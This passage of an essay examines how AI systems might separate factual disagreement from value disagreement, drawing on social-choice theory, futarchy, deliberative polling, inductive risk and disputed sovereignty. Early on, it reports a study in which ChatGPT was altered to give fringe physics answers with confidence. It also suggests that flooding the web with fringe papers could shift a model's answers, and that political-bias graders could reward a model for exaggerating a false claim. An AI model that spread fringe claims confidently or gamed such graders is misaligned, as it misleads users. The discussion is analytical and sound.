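Two experts then marked the answers out of ten for correctness. On six questions about gravitational waves, standard ChatGPT averaged 7.9 and the altered version 1.4. For example, standard ChatGPT described the waves as ripples in spacetime that experiments have confirmed. The altered version's output also treated the waves as real, but described them as oscillations of the gravitational field or quantum vacuum. The non-physicists on the research team said they couldn't have told the good answers from the bad ones without help.

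The experts on the team who marked the answers had also written the questions, and the paper doesn't say whether they knew which version had produced each answer. Still, a slight bias in marking wouldn't explain a gap of more than six points.

The study shows that someone can easily make a chatbot present fringe science with confidence. It doesn't show that chatbots do so by themselves, and the standard version's marks suggest that GPT-5.1 mostly gave the mainstream answer on these questions. Collins and colleagues think models usually do this because mainstream work dominates online material on technical subjects. If so, this protection against fringe answers depends on mainstream work outnumbering fringe work, and a campaign that filled the internet with fringe papers could change a model's answers without anyone touching its settings.

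In a subtler test, the researchers asked several models to write up a supposed discovery in which a black hole of 1,000 solar masses was merging with a neutron star of 10 solar masses. Only one or two of the models pointed out that a neutron star can't be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses. None pointed out that the detector couldn't have picked up such a system. A model that gives the consensus answer to a familiar question may still fail to correct a false claim that a user builds into a request.

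### What tests of political bias reward

Developers also test their models for political bias, and a badly designed test could encourage false balance. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an automated test that gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing political perspectives, such as one for help defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for help defending Republican healthcare policy. The test has 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics. The requests include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and evaluations of evidence.

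Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the responses on even-handedness, acknowledgment of opposing perspectives, and refusals. Even-handedness means helping both sides with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

| Model | Even-handedness | Responses acknowledging opposing perspectives | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | not stated | not stated |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | near zero |
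| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | not stated | not stated |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Anthropic treats the differences among the top four as negligible. It also warns that the models ran with different settings and that the test measures only one response at a time. Since a Claude model was grading other Claude models, Anthropic checked some of the results with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude's judgments of even-handedness 92% of the time. Human graders doing a similar task agreed 85% of the time. This shows that the AI graders applied the criteria consistently, but the criteria could still be wrong for some questions.

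Under the test's published criteria, a model could lose marks for declining to balance a settled fact. Suppose one user asks for an essay arguing that humans are warming the climate and another asks for one arguing that they aren't. A model that writes the first essay but answers the second request with a short correction has treated the two users differently, so it should lose marks for even-handedness. Declining the second request outright counts as a refusal. The model would also do worse on opposing perspectives if its first essay didn't mention the sceptics' case.

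It may be reasonable for a model to lose marks for uneven help with persuasive essays, since someone who asks for one knows that it will be one-sided, and a debating student may need the weaker case. Analytical requests are more troubling, because the user wants to know what research supports a position or how good the evidence for it is. When the evidence is lopsided, an honest model has to offer one user stronger evidence than the other. A grader looking for "strength of evidence" on both sides could mistake this for bias, while a model that exaggerated the weaker case would score well.

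How often this happens depends on the topics and the instructions to the grader, both of which Anthropic has published. Many political disputes are about values or uncertain facts, and for those the test measures a desirable quality. Anthropic says it wants Claude to be factually accurate and to give multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. By that standard, Claude doesn't need to balance a settled fact with opposing views. But none of the three measures rewards accuracy, so a model could get a perfect score for even-handedness by making equally good cases for a true claim and a false one.

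OpenAI published its own bias test in October 2025, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. One of the five kinds of bias it measures is covering an issue one-sidedly when several legitimate perspectives exist. A model that states a settled fact plainly should therefore not be marked as one-sided, but only if the grader, which is also an AI model, identifies the fact as settled.

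## How can factual disagreement be separated from disagreement about values?

When residents say whether their town should build a bypass, their answers combine what they expect the road to do with how much they care about the results. An AI system could use evidence to judge what the road would do and the public's values to judge how much the results matter, but most opinion surveys record only the combined answer. People can unanimously support a policy while disagreeing deeply about both the facts and the values.

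### Agreement that rests on contradictory beliefs

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. Each man values winning at +1, calling off the duel at 0, and losing, which means dying, at −5. If each thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, each expects 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = +0.4, so both would rather fight. But only one can win, so the total for the two men is 1 − 5 = −4 whoever wins.

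Fighting is worthwhile for a man only if his chance of winning is above five in six. Two opponents can't both have such a good chance, so if both choose to fight, at least one has badly overestimated his odds. If they agreed on the odds, at least one would back down.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, uses "spurious unanimity" to describe people agreeing on what to do for conflicting reasons. The Pareto principle is the rule in economics that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. In Mongin's example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to a neighbour that is modernising quickly. One group wants the old way of life to disappear and expects the bridge to end it. The rest treasure that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience.

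A survey would find 100% support for the bridge, and an AI system that matched the survey would always recommend it, even though one of the groups is wrong about what the bridge will do. Mongin argues that the unanimous preference gives an outside observer no reason to favour the bridge, because the groups' reasons for wanting it conflict. He doesn't conclude that nobody should build it.

Mongin thinks the problem can arise even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. "Cynics" want the old way of life to end but dislike the poor becoming more comfortable, while "sentimentalists" have the opposite preferences. Each group thinks the result it wants outweighs the other, so both support the bridge. Mongin denies that an observer should simply endorse their shared preference.

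This case is less convincing than the duel because each group knows what it is getting and accepts what it gives up, as people do in most political compromises. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, argue that differences in taste are a legitimate basis for a deal because tastes can't be wrong, whereas incompatible beliefs suggest that someone is mistaken. They propose that unanimous support should count only if the same set of beliefs could justify each person's preference.

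The duel fails this test because no shared estimate of the odds would make both men want to fight. Mongin's original bridge might pass. If both groups would welcome the extra convenience, a shared belief that the old way of life will survive would justify building the bridge, even though the first group believes it won't survive. So the test still allows some agreements that depend on a mistake.

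### Two impossibility results

One way to treat facts and values separately is to combine everyone's beliefs into one set of probabilities and everyone's values into one scale, then choose the option that does best on the two together. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, asked whether a group could do this while meeting three conditions. The group's beliefs must depend only on its members' beliefs, and its values only on their values. If all members have the same beliefs, the group must share them. The group must never choose an option when everyone prefers another.

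They proved that only a dictatorial rule for beliefs meets all three conditions, meaning the group always adopts one particular member's probabilities.

The duel shows why averaging fails. Let $q$ be the group's probability that the first man wins, and let $w$ be the weight it gives his values, with $1-w$ for the other man's. The group's expected value for the duel, compared with no duel, is

$$12qw - 6q - 6w + 1$$

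If the group gives the two men's beliefs equal weight, $q$ is one half and the result is −2, however it weights their values. If it weights their values equally, the result is also −2, whatever it believes about the odds. To endorse the duel that both men want, the group has to heavily favor the same man's beliefs and values. For example, if it adopts the first man's 90% estimate, it must also give his values more than about 92% of the weight.

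Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995. He assumed that each individual, and society as a whole, assigns probabilities to events and values to outcomes, and prefers the option with the highest expected value. If people differ enough in both beliefs and values, and society must follow every unanimous strict preference, then society's probabilities or its values must be those of a single person. Under a stronger version of the Pareto principle, which also requires society to be indifferent whenever everyone is, no rule can satisfy all the conditions.

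Both results depend on treating unanimous preferences as binding even when they are spurious. Mongin's proof applies the Pareto principle first to a case where people agree for the same reasons, then to one where they agree for different reasons.

### Separate weights for facts and values

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore weaken the principle so that it applies only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of all the relevant outcomes. If everyone is then indifferent between two options, society must be indifferent too. This version would cover a choice between two bets on a fair coin, but not the duel.

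They prove that society satisfies this condition exactly when its values and its probabilities are both weighted combinations of its members':

$$u_0 = \sum_i a_i u_i \qquad\qquad P_0 = \sum_i b_i P_i$$

Here $u_i$ is person $i$'s value for each outcome, $P_i$ is their probability for each event, and the subscript 0 stands for society. The belief weights $b_i$ add up to 1. The two sets of weights can be completely different. A society can therefore give everyone's values equal weight while giving more weight to the beliefs of people who know more, using estimates of competence like those described earlier.

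Suppose an engineer gives the bypass a 90% chance of cutting traffic and a neighbour gives it 40%. If it works, both value it at +1 compared with not building. If it doesn't, the town loses the meadow for nothing, which the engineer values at −1 and the neighbour at −5.

| Weight on the engineer's forecast | Weight on the engineer's values | Combined chance that traffic falls | Expected value of building |
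|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 65% | −0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 80% | +0.20 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | +0.44 |

Giving the engineer's forecast more weight changes the decision from not building the road to building it. The case for the road looks more than twice as strong in the last row, but only because that row discounts how much the neighbour cares about the meadow. This is Estlund's expert/boss fallacy, because the engineer's knowledge of traffic is no reason to give the engineer's feelings about meadows extra weight.

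The same reasoning applies to panels of experts. Gilboa and colleagues mention an example by the decision theorist Howard Raiffa in which every expert prefers option A, but option B scores higher when someone averages the experts' probabilities and values separately. An AI system that consults experts should therefore look for their forecasts, not just count their recommendations.

The theorem allows this separation but doesn't guarantee fair weights. Some weights can be negative, or one person can have all the weight, unless society accepts further conditions. The theorem also relies on assumptions that few people meet, namely that everyone, including society, maximises expected value using precise probabilities, and that people can divide any uncertain event into less likely ones as finely as they wish.

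Giving everyone's values equal weight also requires a common scale, because we can't tell from people's choices whether one person's −5 is as bad as another's. One proposal is to rescale everyone's values to run from 0 to 1. That would shrink the neighbour's strong feelings about the meadow relative to the engineer's milder ones, which seems unfair if the neighbour has more to lose.

### When everyone agrees on the wrong probability

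A more serious problem is that people can agree on a probability for incompatible reasons. Suppose the town centre's traffic is caused by through lorries, through commuters or parents driving children to school, and the bypass would help with the first two but not the third. Two residents both think there is a 75% chance that the bypass would help. One has ruled out commuters and thinks the cause is 75% likely to be lorries and 25% likely to be the school run. The other has ruled out lorries and thinks it is 75% likely to be commuters and 25% likely to be the school run.

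Both give the bypass a 75% chance of working, so the theorem's condition holds and any average of their beliefs also gives it 75%. But if both are right about what they have ruled out, the cause must be the school run and the bypass can't work. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, give an abstract example with this structure and call the problem complementary ignorance, a term from earlier work by Mongin and Pivato.

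Mongin has an even simpler example. Two people each draw a ball from an urn in which, for example, one ball in ten is white, then put it back without showing anyone. Each says how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even (zero or two). Someone who has drawn a white ball will say 10%, because the total is even only if the other person has also drawn one. If both say 10%, an observer who knows the set-up can infer that both drew white balls and the total is certainly even, although averaging their answers would give 10%.

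If the two people told each other their answers, they would both realise this and change their minds. Deliberation can therefore improve on a survey even when nobody brings new evidence. An AI system that reads people's explanations as well as their conclusions could combine them in the same way.

Pivato and Tchouante also object that the theorem's weighted average of beliefs fits badly with Bayes' rule, the weakness of linear pooling described earlier. Dietrich's *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (2021) avoids this problem by averaging values in the ordinary way but combining beliefs by logarithmic pooling. But the urn's two 10% estimates would be just as misleading under this method.

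Pivato and Tchouante think deciding what is probably true is a question of knowledge and deciding whose interests count is a question of ethics, so one theorem shouldn't settle both. They give a separate condition for each. The condition for values uses events to which people with very different beliefs assign nearly the same probabilities, such as a roulette ball landing on a given number. It makes society's values a weighted sum of individual values but doesn't restrict society's beliefs, so society can choose whichever method of combining evidence suits the question. This fits an AI system well, since it can estimate a policy's effects from scientific studies as well as people's opinions.

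### The discursive dilemma

Separating a question into parts can also change the majority's answer. Suppose three residents agree that the town should build the bypass only if it will cut traffic and if a quieter centre is worth losing the meadow.

| Resident | Will it cut traffic? | Is a quieter centre worth the meadow? | Should the town build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
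| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each resident is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. This is the discursive dilemma, which legal scholars first discussed as a problem for courts with several judges. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (2002), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that when propositions are logically connected in this way, no voting rule can accept every consistent set of individual views, treat all people and all propositions alike, and always produce a complete and consistent result.

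A proportional AI system would have the same problem. If it answered the three questions in these proportions and chose each answer independently, its answers would contradict each other in 13 of 27 conversations (48%). In eight of those 13 it would accept both premises but oppose the road, and in the other five it would reject at least one premise but support the road.

Separating facts from values can resolve this problem, because traffic studies can answer the first question better than a vote can. If they show that the bypass will cut traffic and Carla accepts this, she will support the road, giving it a two-to-one majority. If they show that it won't, all three residents will oppose it. In both cases, a vote on the conclusion gives the same result as combining the evidence with a vote on the value premise.

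However, the evidence rarely shows that a claim is certainly true or false. In *Individual rationality needn't generalize*, an online discussion of the version with judges, one commenter objects to voting on each premise, rounding the results to true or false, and then drawing a conclusion from them. If two independent claims each have a 60% chance of being true, the chance that both are true is only 36%, but someone who rounded both up to "true" would treat anything that followed from them as certain. A system should therefore reason with the probabilities themselves instead of rounding them first.

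Voting on premises can even overrule a unanimous decision. Suppose the residents also ask whether the road will stay within budget, and each of them says no to a different one of the three questions. All three oppose the road, but for each premise, two of the three accept it, so a vote on the premises would lead the town to build the road. Whether that would be a mistake depends on why they disagree. If Carla is wrong about traffic and Anna is wrong about the budget, the unanimous opposition is spurious, and only Ben has a good reason to oppose the road.

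### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Futarchy*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government, "futarchy", whose constitution would separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts. His slogan is "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, and betting markets would estimate which policies would raise it. A proposal would become law when the markets clearly estimate that it would increase expected welfare.

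For the bypass, the council might first agree on a score out of 100 that combines journey times, noise and the area of meadow left after five years. Traders would then bet on the score in two markets. Traders in the first would get their money back if the town didn't build the road, and traders in the second would get theirs back if it did. If the first market predicted a score of 62 and the second predicted 58, the town would build the road.

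Hanson argues that democracies often ignore people who know that a policy will fail, and that markets give such people a reason to speak up and everyone else a reason to keep quiet. He cites cases in which racetrack odds improved on racing experts' predictions, orange juice futures improved on government weather forecasts, and markets at Hewlett-Packard predicted printer sales better than the company's official forecasts. These markets predicted events, however, while futarchy requires predicting what a decision would cause.

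Dynomight makes this the main objection in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*. A bet that is void unless the town builds the bypass shows what traders would expect if they learned that the town had built it, which can differ from the road's own effect. Suppose the council is likely to build the road only if it wins a large government grant, which would improve the town in other ways too. Traders in the "build" market would then predict a high score partly because of the grant, even if the road made no difference.

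Letting the market make the decision doesn't necessarily help. Dynomight imagines two coins, each with its own market. Coin A has a 60% chance of landing heads. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price and pay $1 for heads, and they will cancel the bets on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for coin B. If someone discovers that coin B always lands tails, its price will fall and the traders who bet on it will get their money back. If someone discovers that it always lands heads, its price will rise and those traders will win.

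A reader then ran an experiment in which the organisers revealed the truth about coin B a day before the markets closed. Before the reveal, traders bid coin B's price well above coin A's, as Dynomight had predicted.

Hanson accepts in his reply, *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, that prices can be badly biased when new information arrives after traders have set them but before the decision. He thinks designers can avoid this by letting people with inside information trade, announcing the time of each decision just beforehand, or including "wait" among the options. Making some decisions at random would also remove the bias. These solutions are reasonable for a company with a fixed decision date, but a council that spends years negotiating over land and money would find them harder to use.

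The value side of futarchy has a weakness too, because the market ignores anything voters leave out of the welfare measure. If the council's score included the area of the meadow but not the rare orchids growing there, traders would have no reason to consider the orchids. Hanson (2013) discusses thirty-three design issues in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*. A market also gives more influence to people with more money to bet, who don't always know the most, although Hanson expects poor forecasters to lose their money eventually.

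Small trials of futarchy have begun. Weidener and Shilina, in *Futarchy in decentralized science*, describe a contest in which Optimism, a blockchain project, used conditional markets to rank 23 grant candidates and funded the five that traders expected to attract the most money to its network. That goal is much easier to measure than national welfare. They also compared a research-funding group's past decisions with the decisions futarchy would have produced and found complete agreement. But they estimated the outcomes themselves, without live markets, and already knew what the group had decided, so the agreement provides little evidence about whether futarchy works.

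### Estimating what informed people would want

Another approach uses ordinary surveys to estimate how people would answer if they knew more. The political scientist Scott Althaus applied it to policy questions in *Collective Preferences in Democratic Politics* (2003). Researchers ask people for their opinions, test their political knowledge and record characteristics such as age, income, education and party. They then fit a statistical model of how opinion varies with knowledge among otherwise similar people, and use it to predict how each respondent would answer with a top score on the test and everything else unchanged.

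Suppose half the town's residents own their homes and half rent. Eighty percent of owners know a lot about local transport, compared with 20% of renters. Support for the bypass is as follows:

| Group | Well informed | Poorly informed |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | 40% | 60% |
| Renters | 70% | 50% |

An ordinary survey would find 49% support. Counting only well-informed people would give 46%, but four out of five of them are owners, so that figure mostly reflects what owners want. The statistical method assumes that, with more knowledge, all owners would show the same level of support as informed owners, and all renters the same level as informed renters. Averaging the two groups, which are equal in size, gives an estimate of 55%. This predicts how people would answer if they knew more while keeping renters' full share of influence.

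Larry Bartels had used the same idea to study US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992 in *Uninformed Votes* (1996). Individual voters' choices differed from his estimates of their fully informed choices by about 10 percentage points on average. Many but not all of these differences cancelled out across the electorate. Sitting presidents did about 5 points better than they would have with fully informed voters, and Democratic candidates did almost 2 points better. So the common hope that uninformed voters' mistakes cancel out seems only partly justified.

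The method assumes that well-informed and poorly informed people with the same recorded characteristics differ only in what they know. This is doubtful, since people who follow politics closely may also care about different things. Althaus found that informed opinion tended to be more liberal on social issues such as abortion. Better factual knowledge could explain this, but so could differences in values that the survey didn't record.

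The knowledge test can also measure the wrong thing. Someone might know which party controls Congress and who the chief justice is without knowing anything about traffic. And knowing more about politics doesn't always bring people closer to the evidence. In the Pew survey described earlier, highly educated Republicans were more likely than the least educated to blame natural patterns for global warming. If political knowledge had the same effect as education, a model would predict fully informed Republicans to be further from the scientific consensus. A developer who used such estimates to learn what people value would still need another source for the facts.

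### Deliberative polls

Researchers can also inform people and ask them again, rather than estimate what they would think if they knew more. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, organisers first survey a random sample of the public. They then invite the respondents to a meeting, usually over a weekend, and send them briefing materials that people on different sides of the issue have checked. Participants discuss the issue in small groups with trained moderators and question panels of experts and politicians. At the end, they answer the original survey again.

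The first national deliberative poll took place in Manchester in 1994, when about 300 people from across Britain spent a weekend discussing crime. The share who thought that sending more offenders to prison was an effective way to reduce crime fell from 57% before the meeting to 38% afterwards, according to Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell in *Considered Opinions* (2002).

Whether prison reduces crime is mainly a factual question, so this result shows that information and discussion can change beliefs that influence people's views on policy. It doesn't show that the new majority was right. An AI system should use research on crime to assess how well prison works, whatever the participants concluded. The participants' answers are more useful on questions of value, such as how to weigh punishment against rehabilitation, because by then they have had time to hear what each option involves.

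Pollsters have to ask about facts and values in separate questions. If the organisers of a deliberative poll about the bypass asked only whether the town should build it, a rise in support from 49% to 60% could mean that people had learned something about traffic or that they had come to care less about the meadow. Organisers could ask participants how much traffic they expect with and without the road, and then whether they would accept losing the meadow if traffic fell by 10%, 20% or 40%. Answers to the second question would remain useful if a later study changed the traffic forecast.

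The organisers also have much influence, since they choose the experts and approve the briefing materials. If they give equal time to both sides of a settled factual question, they may create the false balance that Koehler and others studied. If they leave out a serious view, they repeat the gatekeepers' mistake in the ulcer case. Publishing the materials and the names of those who checked them lets outsiders look for both problems. The limited coverage is harder to fix, because a weekend with several hundred people covers one topic, while users ask a chatbot about thousands.

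## Where does the separation of facts from values fail?

These methods all require separating people's factual beliefs from their values. But claims that a drug is safe, that a prison guard was cruel or that an island belongs to Vietnam look factual and still depend partly on values, or on whose authority the speaker accepts.

### How sure is sure enough?

*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that scientists can't avoid value judgments even when they only assess evidence. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting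 or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

The values come in through a threshold like the earlier cut-off for calling a question settled. Let $p$ be the probability that a drug causes serious harm. Calling the drug unsafe when it is harmless is a false alarm, with a cost $F$, because patients go without a useful treatment. Calling it safe when it is harmful is a miss, with a cost $M$. Comparing the expected costs, $(1-p)F$ and $pM$, shows that calling the drug unsafe is better when

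$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss.

Suppose two doctors have read the same trials and both think there is a 20% chance that a drug causes harm. The first considers calling a harmful drug safe nine times as bad as calling a safe drug unsafe, so she calls a drug unsafe when the chance of harm is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. She therefore calls this drug unsafe. The second has patients with no other treatment and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so his threshold is 50% and he calls the drug safe. Their answers to the survey question "Is this drug safe?" would look like a disagreement about the facts, although the doctors disagree only about how bad each mistake is.

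One reply is that an AI system should tell both doctors "20%" and let them apply their own thresholds. Jeffrey (1956) replied similarly to Rudner, arguing that if accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment, scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses instead of accepting or rejecting them. Rudner had anticipated this argument and answered that a scientist who says the probability is 20% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 20%.

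Rudner's answer seems too quick. Someone who says 20% when a better analysis would give 23% has made a much smaller mistake than someone who wrongly says "safe", so values have much less influence on the result. Henschen (2021) argues in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?* that Rudner's later defenders have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Isaac Levi, who objected that the argument confuses deciding what to believe with deciding how to act.

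One of those defenders gives a harder case for Jeffrey, in which values can enter before anyone calculates a probability. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, describes a 1978 study in which Dow Chemical toxicologists gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for liver tumours in the females. US regulators relied heavily on the results. Pathologists re-examined the same slides for the Environmental Protection Agency in 1980 and for the paper industry in 1990, and the tumour counts changed each time. The seven pathologists in the 1990 review couldn't agree on how to classify the abnormalities, so they took majority votes. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

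Suppose 10 out of 50 livers clearly contain a tumour and another six are borderline. A pathologist who counts none of the borderline livers reports a tumour rate of 20%, and one who counts all of them reports 32%. The first risks harm to public health, and the second risks unnecessary costs for industry. Pathologists can usually reduce this problem by examining the livers without knowing which rats received the chemical, because their habits then affect treated and untreated rats in the same way. That didn't fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers and most of the borderline cases were in the higher-dose groups.

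Douglas also points out that a study with 50 rats at each dose can't detect a 1% increase in cancer. If a dose gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group of 50 would have no extra tumours about 60% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ = 0.605). Whether "no significant effect" is enough to call that dose safe depends on who has the burden of proof, which is partly a question of values.

Dioxin's effects are still a matter of fact. MacGillivray (2019) argues that value judgments belong in a structured analysis of the decision, and that scientists shouldn't build them informally into the assessment of risk. Pathologists could follow this advice by reporting borderline livers separately. An AI system could then tell users that the tumour rate is between 20% and 32%, depending on how one counts the borderline cases. This works only for judgments that scientists have recorded, and a long study involves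 many that they haven't. But a survey of how many people fear dioxin wouldn't reveal the unrecorded judgments either.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Someone who calls a guard "cruel" both describes and condemns what the guard did. The philosopher Bernard Williams called concepts like this "thick" and contrasted them with "thin" ones such as "good" and "wrong", which give little information about what an act was like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* also lists "generous" and "tactful", and notes that R. M. Hare had made a similar distinction in 1952.

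Hilary Putnam used the word "cruel" to argue that facts and values are entangled. A historian who writes that a ruler's cruelty provoked a rebellion is making a factual claim about what caused it. Yet a historian who saw nothing wrong with the ruler's conduct would probably choose another word.

Philosophers disagree about whether such a concept can be split into a factual part and an evaluative part, and Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* sorts their theories into reductive and non-reductive views. On a simple reductive view, "cruel" means something like "deliberately causes suffering, which is bad". An AI system could then check the first part against the evidence and leave the second to people's values. John McDowell's "disentangling argument" challenges this view. He thought that someone who didn't understand why people object to cruelty couldn't tell which new cases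 the word covers. For example, a dentist who knowingly causes pain may not be cruel, while children who never speak to a lonely classmate may be cruel even if they don't mean to hurt anyone.

Even if McDowell is right, an AI system can usually describe an act without the disputed word. It can say that the guards kept prisoners awake for three days, and users can then decide whether that was cruel. But a description of torture that avoids the word "cruel" can mislead, because it suggests that there is real doubt about whether the torture was cruel. So it makes sense to use a thick word when hardly anyone disputes the judgment, and to describe the act in plainer terms when many people do.

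Some thick words belong to one moral outlook. The Stanford Encyclopedia's article gives the example of "chaste", which has a point only within a certain kind of sexual morality. A system can explain that a religious community considers some behaviour unchaste without agreeing or disagreeing with the community.

"Poverty" is harder to avoid because governments measure it. The official US measure compares people's incomes with thresholds set in the 1960s from the cost of a basic diet and adjusted for inflation since. The European Union's best-known measure counts people whose income is below 60% of the national median. If everyone's income doubled and prices didn't change, poverty would fall on the US measure but stay the same on the European one.

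"Has poverty fallen?" can have two correct answers if poverty can mean either going without necessities or falling far behind other people. Which answer matters more depends on which of these is the main thing wrong with poverty, and that is a value question. *A benchmark for the detection of metalinguistic disagreements* (2025) suggests that some conflicts between language models and databases are "metalinguistic", meaning that they are about what words mean, even though researchers assume that the model has its facts wrong. With poverty, a system can solve most of the problem by giving both figures and saying what each one measures.

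### When values change what people believe

Asking about facts and values separately doesn't guarantee independent answers. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, asked people about moral dilemmas such as the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save several others. The more strongly participants believed an act was wrong regardless of its consequences, the less likely they thought it was to do good and the more likely to cause harm. The same was true of real controversies such as capital punishment. Someone who thinks executing a murderer is inherently wrong will therefore tend to think executions don't deter murder.

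Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* describes three studies by Liu and Ditto, one of them with 1,567 visitors to a website run by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt. A correlation alone can't show that values change beliefs, since people might also condemn capital punishment because they think it doesn't work. The third study is better evidence. Participants read essays about whether capital punishment is inherently right or wrong, and their beliefs about its costs and benefits changed, even though the essays didn't discuss either. Liu and Ditto concluded that "a clean separation of opinion and fact may be difficult to achieve", at least in moral reasoning.

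Later research has mostly pointed the same way. Colombo, Bucher and Inbar (2015), in *Explanatory Judgment, Moral Offense and Value-Free Science*, found that people judged scientific explanations differently when the hypothesis was morally offensive, even after the researchers took into account how likely participants had thought the hypothesis was beforehand. Offering them money for accuracy didn't remove the bias. This is a warning for Hanson's futarchy, which relies on financial incentives to make people set their values aside. (It isn't a direct test, because in a market, less biased traders can profit from other people's mistakes.)

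*At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) combined the results of 51 experiments on whether people judge the same information more favourably when it supports their politics, and found this bias in both liberals and conservatives. The bias doesn't always appear, though. PsyPost's *Misreading the data* describes research in which participants more committed to gender equality were no more sceptical than others of evidence that hiring favours women, a result that surprised one of the researchers.

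Moral views can lead groups to different factual beliefs. *What Is Right Is Right*, by Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto, describes a process in which people first see an issue in moral terms, then find factual-sounding justifications for their view, and then hear those justifications repeated by people who share it. A resident who loves the meadow might start by feeling that building on it would be wrong, and end up sincerely believing that the bypass won't cut traffic.

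When people's values influence their beliefs, any method that averages those beliefs can be skewed. Suppose traffic studies give the bypass a 70% chance of working, but residents who love the meadow say 50% and the others say 90%. If the two groups are the same size, the average is 70%. If four-fifths of residents love the meadow, the average is 58%, even though the traffic is the same. A council that combined this forecast with residents' values, using separate weights as Gilboa and colleagues propose, would count their love of the meadow twice, once in the forecast and once in the values.

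The best remedy is to take the forecast from traffic studies, ask residents to assume it is correct, and survey them only about their values, as suggested earlier for deliberative polls. Researchers have values too, so a forecast is more convincing when both researchers who want the road and researchers who oppose it have arrived at it. Some residents may also reject the given figure and answer based on what they expect. Asking about several different figures can reduce this problem but probably can't eliminate it.

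### Facts on which authorities disagree

Fane and Surdeanu (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Acknowledge Disputed Facts?* that factual questions can also have more than one legitimate answer, depending on whose sources and authorities one recognises. They collected 1,139 disputed claims from Wikidata, a free online database, and tested whether four language models acknowledged the disputes. None did so reliably, and reasoning before answering did more harm than good. They think a model that confidently gives one answer to such questions fails to represent people, just as it would by giving one answer on a matter of opinion.

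The separation fails, for example, on questions of who owns territory. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses Wikidata to test what models know, mentions that the database lists Loaita Cay, a small island in the South China Sea, under Vietnam, although China and the Philippines also claim it. China has about 1.4 billion people, Vietnam 100 million and the Philippines 115 million. If everyone supported their own government's claim, a model that represented views in proportion to the three countries' combined population would say that the island was Chinese in about 87% of conversations. The accurate answer, which every user should get, is that three countries claim it.

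The same paper discusses Cape Plaka in Crimea, which Wikidata lists under Ukraine. Russia has occupied Crimea since 2014, but it is internationally recognised as Ukrainian. An answer that said only that Ukraine and Russia both claim the cape would be true but falsely balanced, because it would leave out this recognition, the fact that most helps a reader judge the two claims.

*The Role of Large Language Models in the Recognition of Territorial Sovereignty* (2023) describes a test in which ChatGPT gave an answer of this kind about Transnistria, a breakaway region of Moldova. ChatGPT explained that Moldova considers the region part of its territory and that the Transnistrian authorities consider it an independent state. Both statements are correct. But no United Nations member recognises Transnistria, and UN resolutions call for respect for Moldova's territorial integrity. Someone who read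 only ChatGPT's answer might think the rest of the world was divided too.

A system can avoid both mistakes by splitting the question into who governs a place, who claims it, which states recognise the claim and what international bodies have decided. *Ontological Foundations of State Sovereignty* (2025) proposes something similar for databases. A database would record that Taiwan recognises its own sovereignty and that China denies it, rather than recording that Taiwan is or isn't sovereign. Users could then add other states' positions and decide what follows from them.

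This doesn't completely resolve whether Taiwan is a state. The proposal assumes that sovereignty exists only if someone recognises it. Many lawyers instead hold that a territory is a state if it has a permanent population, defined borders and a government that can deal with other states. The Montevideo Convention of 1933 takes this position and says that a state's existence doesn't depend on recognition. People who agree about everything that has happened in Taiwan can therefore disagree about whether it is a state, much as they can with "poverty".

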